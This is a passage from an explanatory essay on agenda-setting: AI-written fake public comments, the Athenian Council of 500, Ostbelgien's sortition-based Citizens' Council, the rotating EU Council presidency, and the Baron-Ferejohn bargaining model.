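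Language models weaken this method too, because they can word every fake comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal website received on the proposal. In a separate test, people did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. Weiss then told the agency that the comments were fake and withdrew them.

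In June 2025 Southern California's air-quality agency narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas heaters after more than 20,000 people had apparently written to oppose them. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in February 2026 that a consultant had organised the messages through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to help write them. When the agency contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written. Three denials do not show how many of the messages were fake, and using AI to help a willing person write a letter is not fraud. But the agency checked only after the messages had arrived, and most public bodies that accept comments by email have no routine way to check who wrote them.

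## Agenda councils drawn by lot: Athens and Ostbelgien

One argument for drawing an agenda council by lot is that companies cannot buy a seat filled by a fair lottery, though they can pay for signatures or send comments in other people's names. Council members also have no campaign to finance and no re-election to worry about. In ancient Athens, a council drawn by lot prepared everything the citizens voted on. Since 2019, a much smaller one has chosen subjects for citizens' assemblies in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium.

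### The Council of 500

Any adult male citizen could attend the Athenian Assembly, which by the later fourth century BC met about 40 times a year and sometimes drew 6,000 people. A crowd of that size cannot prepare its own agenda, so the Council of 500 prepared it. Each of the city's ten tribes supplied 50 members, with seats divided among its villages and city districts roughly in proportion to their size. Officials filled the seats by lot from men over 30 who had volunteered.

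Members of the Athenian council served for one year, and nobody could serve more than twice in his life. Filling its 500 seats every year for a decade therefore took at least 2,500 different men, out of perhaps 30,000 adult male citizens. The city paid members for attending, which helped poorer men to serve. It also questioned them before they took office and reviewed their conduct when they left.

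According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, written by Aristotle or one of his pupils, the Assembly could vote only on matters that the Council had already discussed and put on the written agenda, so the Council screened all public business. But the Council could send the Assembly either a finished proposal or just a subject, and in both cases any citizen could propose an amendment or a different text. In the school-budget example, a resident could have proposed 50 from the floor. In *The Athenian Democracy in the Age of Demosthenes* (1991), Mogens Herman Hansen estimates that about half of the decrees that survive on stone repeated the Council's text and half came from the floor.

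Ordinary citizens could also get a new subject onto the agenda. They could ask the Council to take it up, and the Assembly could order the Council to bring a matter to a later meeting. In each tenth of the year, the Assembly set aside one meeting for petitioners, where anyone could lay down an olive branch as a suppliant and speak about any public or private matter.

Making a proposal carried a personal risk. Any citizen could prosecute the proposer for breaking the law, and a court of several hundred jurors, also drawn by lot, could cancel the decree and fine him. A man convicted three times lost the right to make proposals. This was a kind of admissibility test after the event, much harsher than the tests Swiss committees or Californian sponsors face. It probably deterred careless proposals, but politicians also used it against their rivals, and it must have discouraged people who were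 unsure of the law. A fairly small number of practised speakers dominated the Assembly, even though everyone there was allowed to speak.

### A chair for one day

The ten tribal groups took turns as the Council's executive committee, each for a tenth of the year, in an order decided by lot. The committee called meetings and drew up the agenda. Every day its 50 members chose one of themselves by lot as chairman. He kept the state seal and the keys to the treasuries for a night and a day, and could never hold the post again. In the fifth century he also presided over the Assembly if it met that day. An ordinary Athenian year had 354 days, so about seven in ten of the Council's 500 members served as chairman.

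Nobody could bribe the chairman in advance, because nobody knew who he would be. In the fourth century the Athenians went further and drew nine Council members by lot from the other tribes on the day to chair each meeting, so the committee that had written the agenda no longer controlled the vote on it.

Drawing a new chairman by lot each day prevented him from using the office against the majority, but it also left him with little authority to protect anyone from the majority. In 406 BC the Assembly wanted to try a group of generals together for failing to rescue sailors after a sea battle, although each was entitled to a separate trial. The philosopher Socrates was on the executive committee, and Xenophon, who knew him, writes in one of his works that Socrates was chairman that day. Socrates refused to put the motion to a vote, but the Assembly went ahead, condemned eight generals and executed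 the six who were in the city.

Most residents of Athens could not take part. The lot excluded women, enslaved people and resident foreigners, whose families could live in the city for generations without becoming citizens. Adult male citizens probably made up between a tenth and a fifth of the population. An old law also barred the poorest citizens from office, although officials had stopped enforcing it by the fourth century. Council members were volunteers, and wealthy men seem to be overrepresented among the known members.

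### Bouricius's division of labour

Terrill Bouricius, a former Vermont state legislator, used Athens as a model for lawmaking without elections in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (2013). Others had proposed replacing a chamber of parliament with one large body drawn by lot, but Bouricius divided the work among several bodies because he thought no single one could do all of it well. Drafting laws takes months or years, so it suits people who are keen to serve. A body that makes final decisions in the public's name should be as close to a true cross-section of the public as possible. It therefore has to include people who would never volunteer, and they can be expected to give up only a few days.

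| Body | Task | How people join |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda Council | Chooses the subjects that need a law | By lot from volunteers, for a long term |
| Interest Panels | Write rival proposals on a chosen subject | Anyone who wants to, in small groups |
| Review Panels | Turn the proposals into a bill, with expert help | By lot from volunteers, for a long term |
| Policy Juries | Hear both sides and vote on the bill in secret | By lot from all citizens, for a few days |
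| Rules Council | Sets the procedures for the other bodies | By lot |
| Oversight Council | Supervises staff and hears complaints | By lot |

The Agenda Council chooses subjects but does not write bills or vote on them. If the same people did all three, a lobby would have to win over only one body. People also become attached to a text they have worked on and find it harder to judge, so the vote goes to a Policy Jury that chose neither the subject nor the wording. The separation also gives the Agenda Council less opportunity to choose a subject for the sake of a favourite solution, because when it puts housing on the agenda, for example, it does not know what the bill will say.

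A council drawn by lot could still ignore something that matters to many people, so Bouricius also allowed petitions. If enough citizens sign, a subject goes on the agenda even if the council would not have picked it. This brings back the problem of paid signatures, though they would buy much less than in California. Uber and Lyft could have forced a debate on the status of drivers, but other people would have written the bill.

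A Policy Jury votes yes or no on a single bill, so the Review Panel has the same power as the school superintendent. Bouricius's safeguard is to draw the panel by lot. The panel's median member should then want roughly what the jury's median member wants, unless the draw is unrepresentative, so the panel should have little reason to exploit its power. This safeguard is weaker if the people who volunteer for long service want something different from everyone else.

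No country has tried the whole scheme. The Belgian writer David Van Reybrouck presented it to a wide audience in his book *Against Elections*, and a meeting with him in late 2017 helped persuade Oliver Paasch, the head of Ostbelgien's government, to try something similar.

### How Ostbelgien came to use the lot

Ostbelgien had 77,185 inhabitants when its parliament adopted the model, fewer than many towns, but it makes its own laws on subjects that include education and parts of health policy. Niessen and Reuchamps (2022), who were among the experts who designed the model, describe its origins in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*. In 2017, parliament had asked 20 citizens drawn by lot for advice on childcare, and most of those involved thought it had gone well. After Paasch's conversation with Van Reybrouck, parliament asked the G1000, which Van Reybrouck had helped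 to start, to design a permanent version. Fourteen experts worked on it for three days in July 2018.

The G1000's *Proposal for a model of permanent citizen involvement in the policy-making* (2018) recommended that one standing body choose subjects and that temporary assemblies discuss them. It gave much the same reason as Bouricius, namely that the people who set the agenda should not also decide the content of the proposals.

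Parliament passed the law unanimously on 25 February 2019, although two parties had doubts. The Christian Democrats, then the largest opposition party, thought it went too far and preferred to call assemblies case by case. Vivant, a small party critical of the political system, thought it put too few obligations on politicians. In the debate, Vivant (2019) called the idea sensible in principle but said it did not trust the governing majority. An election was three months away, and Niessen and Reuchamps think opposing more participation would have been risky for any party.

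Ordinary residents had not asked for the model and had no part in designing it. This does not make it a bad design, but it meant that residents did not see the Citizens' Council as their own when it started.

### What the law provides

The 2019 law gave the Citizens' Council 24 members. They are drawn by lot from people who have already sat in a citizens' assembly, so new members know how an assembly works. Under the original rules, members served for 18 months, and a third were replaced every six months. The chair only organises and leads meetings and serves for at most six months, and the post must alternate between men and women.

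Once a year the Council chose subjects for the coming assemblies. The government, a party group in parliament, any two Council members, or at least 100 residents acting together could suggest subjects. The government and each party group could make at most three suggestions a year. The Council was free to ignore all suggestions. It tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority of those present.

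A subject must be compatible with human rights and must fall within Ostbelgien's powers, unless parliament's governing board, the Bureau, allows an exception. The legal study *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht* (Julian Clarenne, 2023) points out that the Council alone judges whether a suggestion meets these conditions. In Switzerland and the European Union, by contrast, the authorities that may have to act on a proposal also decide whether it is admissible.

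The Council then writes the remit, the exact question the assembly must answer. It also decides how many people will take part and for how long, appoints the moderators and suggests experts. Bouricius would have given his Agenda Council less power, because whoever words the question can steer the answer. The G1000 had foreseen this problem and advised keeping questions broad enough for an assembly to find its own solutions.

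An assembly has 25 to 50 members. Anyone aged 16 or over who lives in Ostbelgien may be drawn, including foreign residents, but most holders of political office may not take part. The members aim for consensus on their recommendations. If they can't reach it, they need a four-fifths majority, and they attach any minority opinions.

Parliament has to respond in public. A committee first hears the recommendations and discusses them with the citizens and the responsible minister. It then prepares an opinion on each recommendation and must give specific reasons for any rejection. The citizens discuss these opinions with the committee at a second session, and about a year later a third session examines what politicians have done. When the European Commission withdrew the pesticide proposal it had cited in its reply to Save Bees and Farmers, the initiative's organisers had no right to a similar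 follow-up session.

Neither parliament nor the government has to carry out a recommendation. The G1000 had preferred that a recommendation supported by perhaps 80 percent of an assembly become a draft law, which parliament would have had to vote on. Parliament instead chose the duty to answer recommendations.

One official, the permanent secretary, does most of the practical work, including organising the draw, managing the budget and helping to prepare each assembly. The G1000 had suggested placing the secretary under the ombudsperson, who handles complaints about the administration, because the job needed independence. Under the law, however, parliament's secretary general appoints the permanent secretary, who belongs to parliament's staff.

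### Eight subjects

When the Council first met in September 2019, the only former assembly members were those from the 2017 childcare panel. Six of the Council's members therefore came from that panel, the six parties named one each, and the other 12 were drawn by lot from the population. The Council invited residents to suggest subjects and received almost thirty proposals, according to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Residents could then support up to three of them online. The Council chose working conditions and patient care in the health sector.

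| Assembly | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Care | 7 of 14 recommendations had an effect |
| 2 | Inclusive education | A law created an advisory board for people with disabilities |
| 3 | Affordable housing | 20 proposals led to changes |
| 4 | Digital life | The government's 2024 digital strategy took up several recommendations |
| 5 | Integration of immigrants | Parliament debated the recommendations |
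| 6 | Emotional skills at school | Parliament adopted its final report in March 2026 |
| 7 | Growing old in Ostbelgien | A committee presented parliament's reply in March 2026 |
| 8 | Spatial planning | The assembly handed over about 13 recommendations in autumn 2026 |

Parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or in modified form, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article on a German website that promotes citizens' assemblies. After the assembly on care, for example, the government created scholarships for student nurses who agree to work in the region, and care homes had to set up councils for residents' relatives. *The Ostbelgien Model*, a case study by the British foundation Carnegie UK, describes a further result, a ban on smartphones in schools. One group of citizens proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued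 for a complete ban, and the complete ban took effect in 2025.

The figure of 41 probably exaggerates the assemblies' influence, because it includes recommendations that parliament changed, and some of the improvements might have come anyway. For example, the government raised pay in the care sector by an average of about 12 percent, but many governments were under pressure to do that during the pandemic. In *The Ostbelgien Model*, a five-year review, Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report that early recommendations were often too vague to turn into law or asked for things that already existed in some form. Organisers then encouraged members to explain each recommendation, so that politicians could act on its aim even if they could not use its text.

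Almost everyone who has evaluated the model is close to it. Velghe and colleagues belong to the university team that observes it, and their co-authors Niessen and Reuchamps helped to design it. The most detailed published count comes from campaigners for sortition. The facts in these sources are probably sound, but outsiders might have asked harder questions, such as whether parliament would have discussed the same subjects without the Council. Most regional governments deal with care, housing and education, and the overlap between early recommendations and existing policy also suggests that the Council has mostly chosen subjects politicians were already working on.

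Parliament fulfils its duty to answer. The seventh assembly presented its recommendations to a committee on 17 December 2025, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community. Eleven weeks later, assembly members met politicians to discuss the reply, according to the committee's record, *Ausschuss IV*. The whole process takes much longer. Parliament received the sixth assembly's recommendations in November 2024 and held the final vote on them on 30 March 2026, according to its official timeline, *Ausschuss II*.

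Politicians have also learned to reject recommendations openly. According to BRF, the region's public broadcaster, José Grommes of the largest governing party said in the debate on the integration assembly that parliament could not carry out every recommendation exactly as written and should explain where compromise was necessary.

### Parliament takes back a subject

In 2024, parliament changed the law to drop the 100-signature threshold for suggesting a subject, because groups of residents had rarely reached it. A single resident can now make a suggestion. A hundred people are little more than a tenth of a percent of Ostbelgien's population, a much smaller share than a Swiss initiative needs. But a Swiss committee that collects enough signatures gets a binding vote, whereas 100 signatures in Ostbelgien secured only a suggestion that the Council could ignore, and few people will organise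 a campaign for that.

The other change gave parliament a direct role, since at least one of the subjects must now come from the Bureau, which represents all the party groups. Stephan Pesch of BRF reported that the Council will be able to choose from three proposals. Parliament also replaced the original plan of one to three assemblies a year with five in each five-year term, because the staff and the Council could not keep up with the recommendations.

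If the Council can only choose among three subjects proposed by the Bureau, the parties have excluded every other subject for that assembly. The Council still chooses freely for the other assemblies. Velghe and colleagues see an advantage if the change lets citizens advise on decisions that politicians are about to make, but think parliament's control over the agenda needs watching. Four free choices in five years are enough for the Council to remain an independent agenda setter. It would be much weaker if the Bureau also limited its choice for a second or third assembly.

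The Council still asks the public for its other subjects. In late 2026 it invited all residents to propose subjects for the next assembly and vote on the proposals, according to BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*.

Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council is also much less powerful than the Athenian Council of 500 because it cannot keep issues off parliament's agenda. Athenians could vote only on what their Council had put on the agenda, whereas Ostbelgien's parliament can discuss whatever it likes. The Citizens' Council can only make legislators respond to issues they might have preferred to avoid.

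### Paris puts the tasks back together

The Paris city council created a permanent Citizens' Assembly in October 2021. The city draws its 100 members by lot, and they choose subjects and may also develop proposals themselves. In July 2024 the city council adopted a text on homelessness that members had helped to write. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, the assembly can also evaluate past policies and choose the theme of the city's participatory budget, which is money that residents decide how to spend.

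Members who have chosen a subject have a good reason to finish the work on it, and they don't need to explain to a second group why it matters. But Paris gives up the protection that Bouricius and the G1000 wanted, because a majority of the members can choose a subject with a solution in mind. The elected city council limits this risk by keeping the final vote. In Brussels, by contrast, the regional parliament decides what to discuss, and committees of 15 politicians and 45 citizens then write the recommendations together.

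### Can the staff steer the Council?

Members of the Ostbelgien Council serve for a short time and depend on the secretary, who stays on and knows the law, the budget, the experts and the history of every earlier recommendation. The secretary could make one subject look practical and another hopeless without anyone noticing. Clarenne notes that the post also remains tied to parliament, so the secretary's influence could favour parliament.

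The Council has some defences. It can give the secretary instructions, and the secretary attends its meetings without a vote. Its members have all been through an assembly, so they have some idea of what good information and fair moderation look like. Since only a third of them change at a time, experienced members can warn new ones. Velghe and colleagues also found that the Council has become more active. Its members now set up informal meetings with ministers about earlier recommendations and sit in on committee meetings, although the original law only entitled them to reports from the secretary.

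None of the evaluations found that the secretary had manipulated a choice. Moving the post to the ombudsperson's office would still be worthwhile because it would make parliament's influence less likely, but it would not address the influence of the secretary's own opinions. Bouricius proposed a separate Oversight Council for that problem, which a region with one full-time secretary may find hard to justify.

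### Who says yes?

Most people who are invited decline. The secretary invited 1,000 residents to join the first Council, and 115 accepted. Niessen and Reuchamps consider this a good result because the average for comparable bodies is about 5 percent. Bertelsmann Stiftung gave a later acceptance rate of just over 9 percent. For the seventh assembly, the Parliament of the German-speaking Community wrote to about 2,000 people to fill about 30 seats, according to its press release *Bürgerdialog* (2025).

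The organisers try to correct for this with a second draw among those who said yes, which balances age, sex, place of residence and social background. They also pay members, who received €64 for a short meeting and twice that for a long one when the model began, and they offer help with childcare and language. A balanced draw can ensure that the assembly has enough young people or people without a degree, but not that they are typical of their group. A young person who gives up five Saturdays to discuss care homes is probably more interested in politics, or more trusting of politicians, than one who threw the letter away.

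Some members also drop out. The last four meetings of the second assembly drew 23, 17, 21 and 18 people, according to the observers' report, *Beobachtungsbericht zur zweiten Bürgerversammlung des Permanenten Bürgerdialogs*. All four figures are below 25, the legal minimum size of an assembly. The pandemic explains part of this, since two of the meetings took place online and many of those absent from the first online meeting reported that they were ill.

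Self-selection matters even more for the agenda than for the recommendations. To reach the Council, a person must accept an invitation, get a seat in an assembly, and then agree to serve again. If people who distrust politics drop out at each step, the subjects that trouble them may never reach the agenda.

Supporters can fairly reply that every other route to the agenda also favours the willing. Elections attract ambitious people, and petitions and initiatives attract those who are already organised. Athenians also volunteered for the Council of 500. In Ostbelgien, the open call for subjects lets residents who would never join an assembly send in ideas, but it cannot fully correct the bias because Council members choose among those ideas. Compulsory service, as on a jury, would do more. Clarenne doubts that people would accept it and argues that sincere discussion depends on voluntary participation.

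### Nobody to vote out

Voters can remove a politician who ignores a subject they care about, but not a member of the Citizens' Council, who does not formally represent them and never has to explain a choice to them. Clarenne reports that Belgium's Council of State, which advises on draft laws, similarly wrote in 2020 that a draw does not create the link between citizens and representatives that an election does.

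The usual reply is that members serve briefly and decide nothing, since elected politicians have the final say. This works well for the assemblies but less well for the Council, whose choice of subject is final. If the Council passes over a suggestion, the people who made it cannot force it to take the subject up. Bouricius's petition would let them do so, and Ostbelgien could copy it by guaranteeing an assembly on any subject that gathers a large number of signatures. The region's experience with 100 signatures suggests that few groups would use this right, although they would gain more from it.

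Athens held its councillors to account through audits and prosecutions. Punishing members of a modern agenda council for choosing housing over transport would be absurd, and it would scare away the people the council most needs. The council could instead publish its reasons for each choice, which would be a gentler form of accountability.

It would help only if people knew that the Council existed. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that in an April 2020 survey, about half the population had heard of the model. That was not a bad result little more than a year after the law passed, but the model still seemed to be little known four years later, when only about three dozen people came to an information event for its fifth anniversary, according to Olivier Krickel of BRF.

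Most residents will never take part in it, either. Clarenne cites an estimate that each resident has a 67 percent chance of being drawn at some point in life, but this can only refer to receiving a letter of invitation. At about 30 seats a year, 60 years of assemblies would provide 1,800 places in a community of 77,000, and some people would serve more than once. In Athens, where the Council alone had 500 seats a year, a man who wanted to serve could reasonably expect to do so.

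### Parliament can abolish it

The parliament that created the Citizens' Council by law can also repeal that law. In Madrid, a new city government abolished the Observatorio de la Ciudad, a body drawn by lot that the city had set up in 2019, according to *When sortition becomes an institution*, an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for more citizen participation.

A parliament can weaken a body drawn by lot without repealing the law behind it. Oregon still has a law for its Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a group drawn by lot examines a ballot measure and reports to voters, but Mehr Demokratie notes that the state has not held one regularly for years. In Ostbelgien, the Bureau has to approve the Council's budget, which was €90,000 in 2019. Cutting that budget would mean fewer or shorter assemblies, and would attract much less publicity than a vote to abolish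 them.

The law also has an uncertain constitutional basis. Belgium's constitution requires public powers to be exercised in the way it lays down, and it does not mention citizens' assemblies. Clarenne explains that parliament avoided asking the Council of State for an opinion in 2019 because the model's supporters feared a damaging one. When the Council of State examined a similar plan from Wallonia in 2020, it found no conflict with the constitution, partly because the Walloon parliament would not have to debate the recommendations. Ostbelgien's parliament does have to debate them, and must give reasons for rejecting any. This duty gives the model much of its influence, but it therefore also makes the model easier to challenge. Clarenne recommends amending the constitution to remove the doubt.

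So far the politicians have kept their promise. Every party voted for the law and supported the changes in 2024. The model survived the pandemic and a change of government after that year's election. Velghe and colleagues credit the law, which obliges parliament to keep holding assemblies, and consider the future of similar projects in Brussels and Wallonia less secure. The Council's limited power may also have protected it, because parliament gives up little by tolerating a body that can only ask it to listen. Nobody yet knows how the parties would react if the Council repeatedly chose subjects that embarrassed them.

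The Council of 500 was far more powerful, but it still could not defend itself. In 411 BC, during a long war with Sparta, a group of Athenians who wanted to end the democracy began murdering their opponents. The Council and the Assembly kept meeting, but according to the historian Thucydides they discussed only what the conspirators had approved, and the conspirators supplied the speakers and checked their speeches beforehand. At a meeting outside the city walls, the conspirators had the Assembly suspend prosecutions for unlawful proposals, then proposed a new government of 400 men. The Four Hundred soon entered the Council's chamber with hidden daggers, paid the members for the rest of their term and told them to leave, which they did. The crews of the Athenian fleet at Samos rejected the new regime. It collapsed within months, and by 410 Athens again had a Council drawn by lot.

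## Chairs that rotate: the presidency of the EU Council

The presidency of the Council of the EU passes from one member state to the next every six months, whereas the chair in Athens changed hands every day. In the Council, national ministers amend and adopt laws together with the European Parliament. According to the Council, Ireland holds the presidency until 31 December 2026, for the eighth time.

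Each member state holds the presidency for six months, whether it is Malta or Germany, and a full round of 27 states takes thirteen and a half years. Rotation spreads agenda power among the governments that already vote in the Council, but gives no new power to anyone outside it.

### What the chair controls

The presiding government convenes and chairs meetings at almost every level, from the ministers down to the working parties where officials go through draft laws in detail. Ireland chairs around 180 working parties and committees during its term, according to eolas Magazine. The presiding government's officials draft the agendas and decide how much time each item gets. They maintain the text being negotiated and can suggest compromises. They also represent the Council in the informal talks with the Parliament and the Commission that settle most EU laws.

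Part of this power comes from allocating meeting rooms and interpreters. *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency* (Häge, 2017) describes how one official from the presiding country divides them among the working parties, whose chairs generally ask for more than the Council has. When requests conflict, this official can follow the presidency's priorities.

Any member state, or the Commission, can formally demand that an item go on the Council's agenda. Häge argues that they have little reason to do so, because it disrupts the timetable and a new chair will take over within six months. Under the Council's handbook, the presidency should be neutral about the content of laws, but may let its political priorities influence which ones it works on first.

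The presidency cannot propose a law itself, because nearly every proposal has to come from the Commission. Until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, the rotating presidency also chaired the European Council, the separate body in which the heads of state or government set the Union's general direction. A permanent President, who serves a term of two and a half years that can be renewed once, now chairs the European Council and manages its agenda. Vaznonytė (2022), in *Entrepreneurs of Compromise*, explains that the EU's foreign policy chief now chairs the foreign ministers' meetings and that the finance ministers of the euro countries also meet outside the presidency's control.

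Governments also have to plan in groups of three. Ireland shares an 18-month programme with Lithuania, which will preside in the first half of 2027, and Greece, which will preside in the second, according to the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Trio programme*. Each government then writes a more detailed programme for its own six months. The shared programme is meant to provide continuity, but it constrains them less than one might expect. Vaznonytė notes that the groups deliberately combine countries from different parts of Europe, which often makes their programmes broad, and that the programmes tend to be out of date before the 18 months end.

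### Adding, structuring and excluding

Many researchers used to describe the presidency as a responsibility without power. The political scientist Jonas Tallberg (2003) disagreed, and distinguished three ways a chair can shape an agenda. The chair can add a new subject, structure the agenda by emphasizing some subjects over others, or exclude a subject. Tallberg illustrated these three ways mainly with the six presidencies from 1999 to 2001.

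Finland used its 1999 presidency to add a policy for the EU's northern neighbourhood to the Council's agenda. It had already spent years raising awareness of the idea among other governments. As chair, it wrote this "Northern Dimension" into its programme, put it on the agendas of several groups of ministers and held a ministerial conference on it. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2019), a review of the research, treats this as evidence that a presidency can establish a new issue. But the earlier groundwork makes it hard to tell how much holding the presidency contributed.

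In the same year, Germany used the chair to keep a subject off the agenda. Governments had informally agreed on a law about scrapping old cars and only had to adopt it formally. The German government had turned against the agreement, so it postponed adoption until the end of its term and used the time to gather enough states to block the law. The law still passed in 2000, but the delay gave Germany a chance to renegotiate an agreement the other governments had considered settled.

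A chair can also exclude a subject by doing nothing. Britain had serious objections to a law limiting working hours and stalled the negotiations when it held the presidency in 1992, but the Council adopted the law the following year. Mareike Kleine, whose study of this case Häge discusses, argues that a presidency with a stake in a law keeps that law off the agenda because the other states would not trust its compromises. Häge adds that those states may even prefer a pause to long talks under a biased chair.

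Structuring the agenda is less dramatic and probably more common. A presidency can hold extra meetings on a favoured law, bring in ministers earlier, or start talks with the Parliament sooner. Vaznonytė considers the power to add subjects "almost non-existent" since Lisbon, because the presidency no longer chairs the summits and must fit its plans into an 18-month programme. It can still structure the agenda and exclude items.

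### How much attention moves

Case studies show what a chair can do, but researchers tend to choose striking cases. To find out how far attention shifts from one presidency to the next, Häge obtained the Council's records of working-party meetings from 1995 to 2014. The raw files had 78,959 entries. He sorted the meetings into 17 policy areas and calculated what share of each month's meeting time went to each area.

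He then removed the long-term trend in each area and divided the remaining variation into differences between presidencies, regular differences between months of the year, and everything else. If presidencies only followed inherited timetables and reacted to events, the differences between them should have been close to zero.

In research policy, differences between presidencies accounted for about 37 percent of the variation. The figure was 29 percent in telecommunications and in development aid, and 28 percent in fisheries. It was only 10 percent in transport and 6 percent in education and culture, and there was no effect for the environment. Häge suggests that the chair has little discretion over environmental policy because a single working party handles nearly all of it and, by convention, meets every week.

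The shifts were moderate. They were largest in relative terms in research, whose share of meeting time under a typical presidency was about 31 percent above or below the average. If research normally took 4 percent of the time, for example, it would take a little over 5 percent under one presidency and a little under 3 percent under another. In most other areas the typical shift was between 5 and 20 percent.

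These figures do not prove that governments were following their own priorities, because Häge had no reliable way to measure what each government wanted. A crisis that lasted for just one presidency would produce the same pattern in his data. He calls the analysis a "hoop test", meaning that a failure would have refuted the idea of a powerful chair, while a pass only leaves it possible. Some of the missing evidence comes from a study of laws on health and safety at work, covering 12 presidencies. Presidencies that gave the subject priority scheduled more working-party meetings on it.

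In *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, Vaznonytė (2020) coded the 40 programmes that presidencies published between 1997 and 2017 by policy topic. Since the Lisbon Treaty, programmes have differed from one another by about 30 percent on average, which means that roughly 30 percent of a programme would have to move to other topics to match the balance of the next, while the rest is inherited. Of the explanations she tested, the importance that the government itself attached to an issue best explained how much space the issue received.

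That result links the changes to what governments care about, which Häge could not do. But a programme is a statement of intent, and a government can give a subject several pages without expecting progress on it. The two studies are stronger together because one shows that governments plan to emphasise different subjects, and the other shows that the Council's working time does change with the presidency.

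### Does the chair get better laws?

A government may be able to speed up a law without changing its content. In *The Council Presidency*, Warntjen (2008) tested whether presiding states also got outcomes closer to what they wanted. He selected 94 disputed issues from a data set on 66 legislative proposals pending around 1999 and 2000, when the EU had 15 members. Experts had placed each government's position on every issue on a scale from 0 to 100.

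To judge whether a state had done well, Warntjen made two estimates of what would have happened without a powerful chair. The first assumes hard bargaining, in which the least eager state whose vote is needed gets its way. The second assumes compromise, so the outcome is an average of all positions, weighted by each state's voting power and how much it cares. A state succeeded if the actual law was closer to its position than the estimate was.

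The next table gives a state's estimated chance of success by whether it held the presidency when the law was signed and whether the Commission also supported the change it wanted.

| Estimate and Commission's position | Not presiding | Presiding at signature |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining, no Commission support | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Hard bargaining, Commission support | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise, no Commission support | 28.2% | 43.7% |
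| Compromise, Commission support | 49.9% | 66.3% |

Holding the presidency at the end of the legislative process raised a state's chance of success by 15 to 23 percentage points, about as much as the Commission's support did. Holding it when the Commission introduced the proposal, or when ministers first reached political agreement, brought no reliable benefit.

This pattern is odd if the chair gains by writing clever compromises, since those should matter most when ministers first agree. Warntjen suggests that the presidency may benefit from private information and time pressure in the last stage, or may influence the timing of decisions more than their content. Häge makes a related criticism of this whole line of research, arguing that a presidency will push a law to a final vote if it likes the text and let it wait if it does not. The presidency would then appear successful in the data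 even if it had not changed the text.

Choosing when to finish a law is a form of agenda power, but a weaker one than rewriting the law. The best evidence that presiding states gain something more tangible comes from how money was distributed. Häge reports that states presiding during budget negotiations received a higher share of EU transfers, and that presidencies directed more development aid to their country's former colonies. He finds this puzzling because the other governments could easily see it happening and had the votes to stop it.

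### Why the summits look different

Alexandrova and Timmermans (2013), in *National Interest versus the Common Good*, found no such advantage in the European Council. They studied 25 presidencies held by Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom in the years when the rotating presidency still chaired the summits. For each one, they compared the topics in the government's last annual policy speech at home with those in the written conclusions of the summits it chaired. If presidencies had imposed their domestic agendas, topics that took up more of the speech should also have taken up more of the conclusions. Holding the presidency made no difference for any of the five countries.

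Some of the disagreement with Häge arises because the studies covered different bodies. A presidency held only a few summits in six months, and wars, economic crises and unfinished business could fill them. Every head of government also cared strongly about what went into the conclusions. Working parties meet constantly and out of public view, so a chair can give one of them an extra day without senior politicians objecting.

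The studies also measured different things. A speech to a national audience covers schools, hospitals and taxes, and a government may want something different from the EU. Broad topics can also hide success. Finland's Northern Dimension, for example, would have counted as foreign policy, which always took up a large part of the conclusions. Häge's method would pick up a change in working time whatever caused it, which makes it more likely to find an effect. Alexandrova and Timmermans required a match with priorities at home, so they could miss a real effect.

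These results are therefore compatible. A rotating chair can moderately shift officials' attention and delay laws it dislikes. Its influence on the content of laws is less certain, and it seems to have had little control over what the heads of government discussed.

### A proposer chosen at random

The EU presidency is a fairly weak agenda setter, because other governments can amend its texts or wait for the next chair. We can therefore learn little from it about what rotation would do if the chair could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as the superintendent could with the school budget. David Baron and John Ferejohn analysed such a chair in *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989).

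Suppose five members have to divide a fixed sum of 1. A random draw gives one of them the right to propose a division, and each member has a 1/5 chance of being drawn. The members vote on the proposal immediately, without amendments, and it passes if at least three vote for it. If it fails, nobody receives anything yet and there is another draw.

The result depends on several assumptions. Each member has one vote and cares only about her own share. Members value a share received later as much as one received now (no discounting), and there is no limit on the number of draws. They treat every round alike, so they neither reward nor punish each other for what happened earlier. An indifferent member votes yes, and a proposer who needs partners picks them at random.

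A member who votes no gets another draw. The five members are in the same position before any draw, and the whole sum will eventually be shared out, so each expects 1/5 of it. She will therefore accept any offer of at least 1/5.

The proposer has her own vote and needs two more. She offers 1/5 each to two members and nothing to the other two. She keeps 3/5, three times what she could expect from another draw, so she makes the offer and it passes in the first round.

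We can now check that each member expects 1/5 before the draw. She has a 1/5 chance of being the proposer and getting 3/5. She has a 4/5 chance of not being the proposer, and half of the non-proposers become partners, so she has a 2/5 chance of getting 1/5 as a partner and a 2/5 chance of getting nothing. Her expected share is 1/5 × 3/5 + 2/5 × 1/5 + 2/5 × 0 = 3/25 + 2/25 = 1/5.

The procedure is perfectly fair beforehand but leads to very unequal results. How unequal they are depends on how many votes the proposer needs, because she must give up 1/5 for each extra vote.

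| Votes needed out of five | Proposer keeps | Partners, at 1/5 each | Members with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4 | 0 |

In this version of the model, the proposer has no advantage if everyone has to agree. This version leaves out that, in practice, a single member can delay a decision for everyone, and delay usually does some harm.

Under majority rule too, the proposer gains when delay shrinks the sum. If it shrinks by a tenth after every failed vote, another draw is worth only 0.18 to each member, and the proposer can keep 0.64. If there is no second draw, and members get nothing when the proposal fails, she can keep everything. Only the possibility of another draw protects the other members, just as only the legal fallback protected the voters in the school-budget example.

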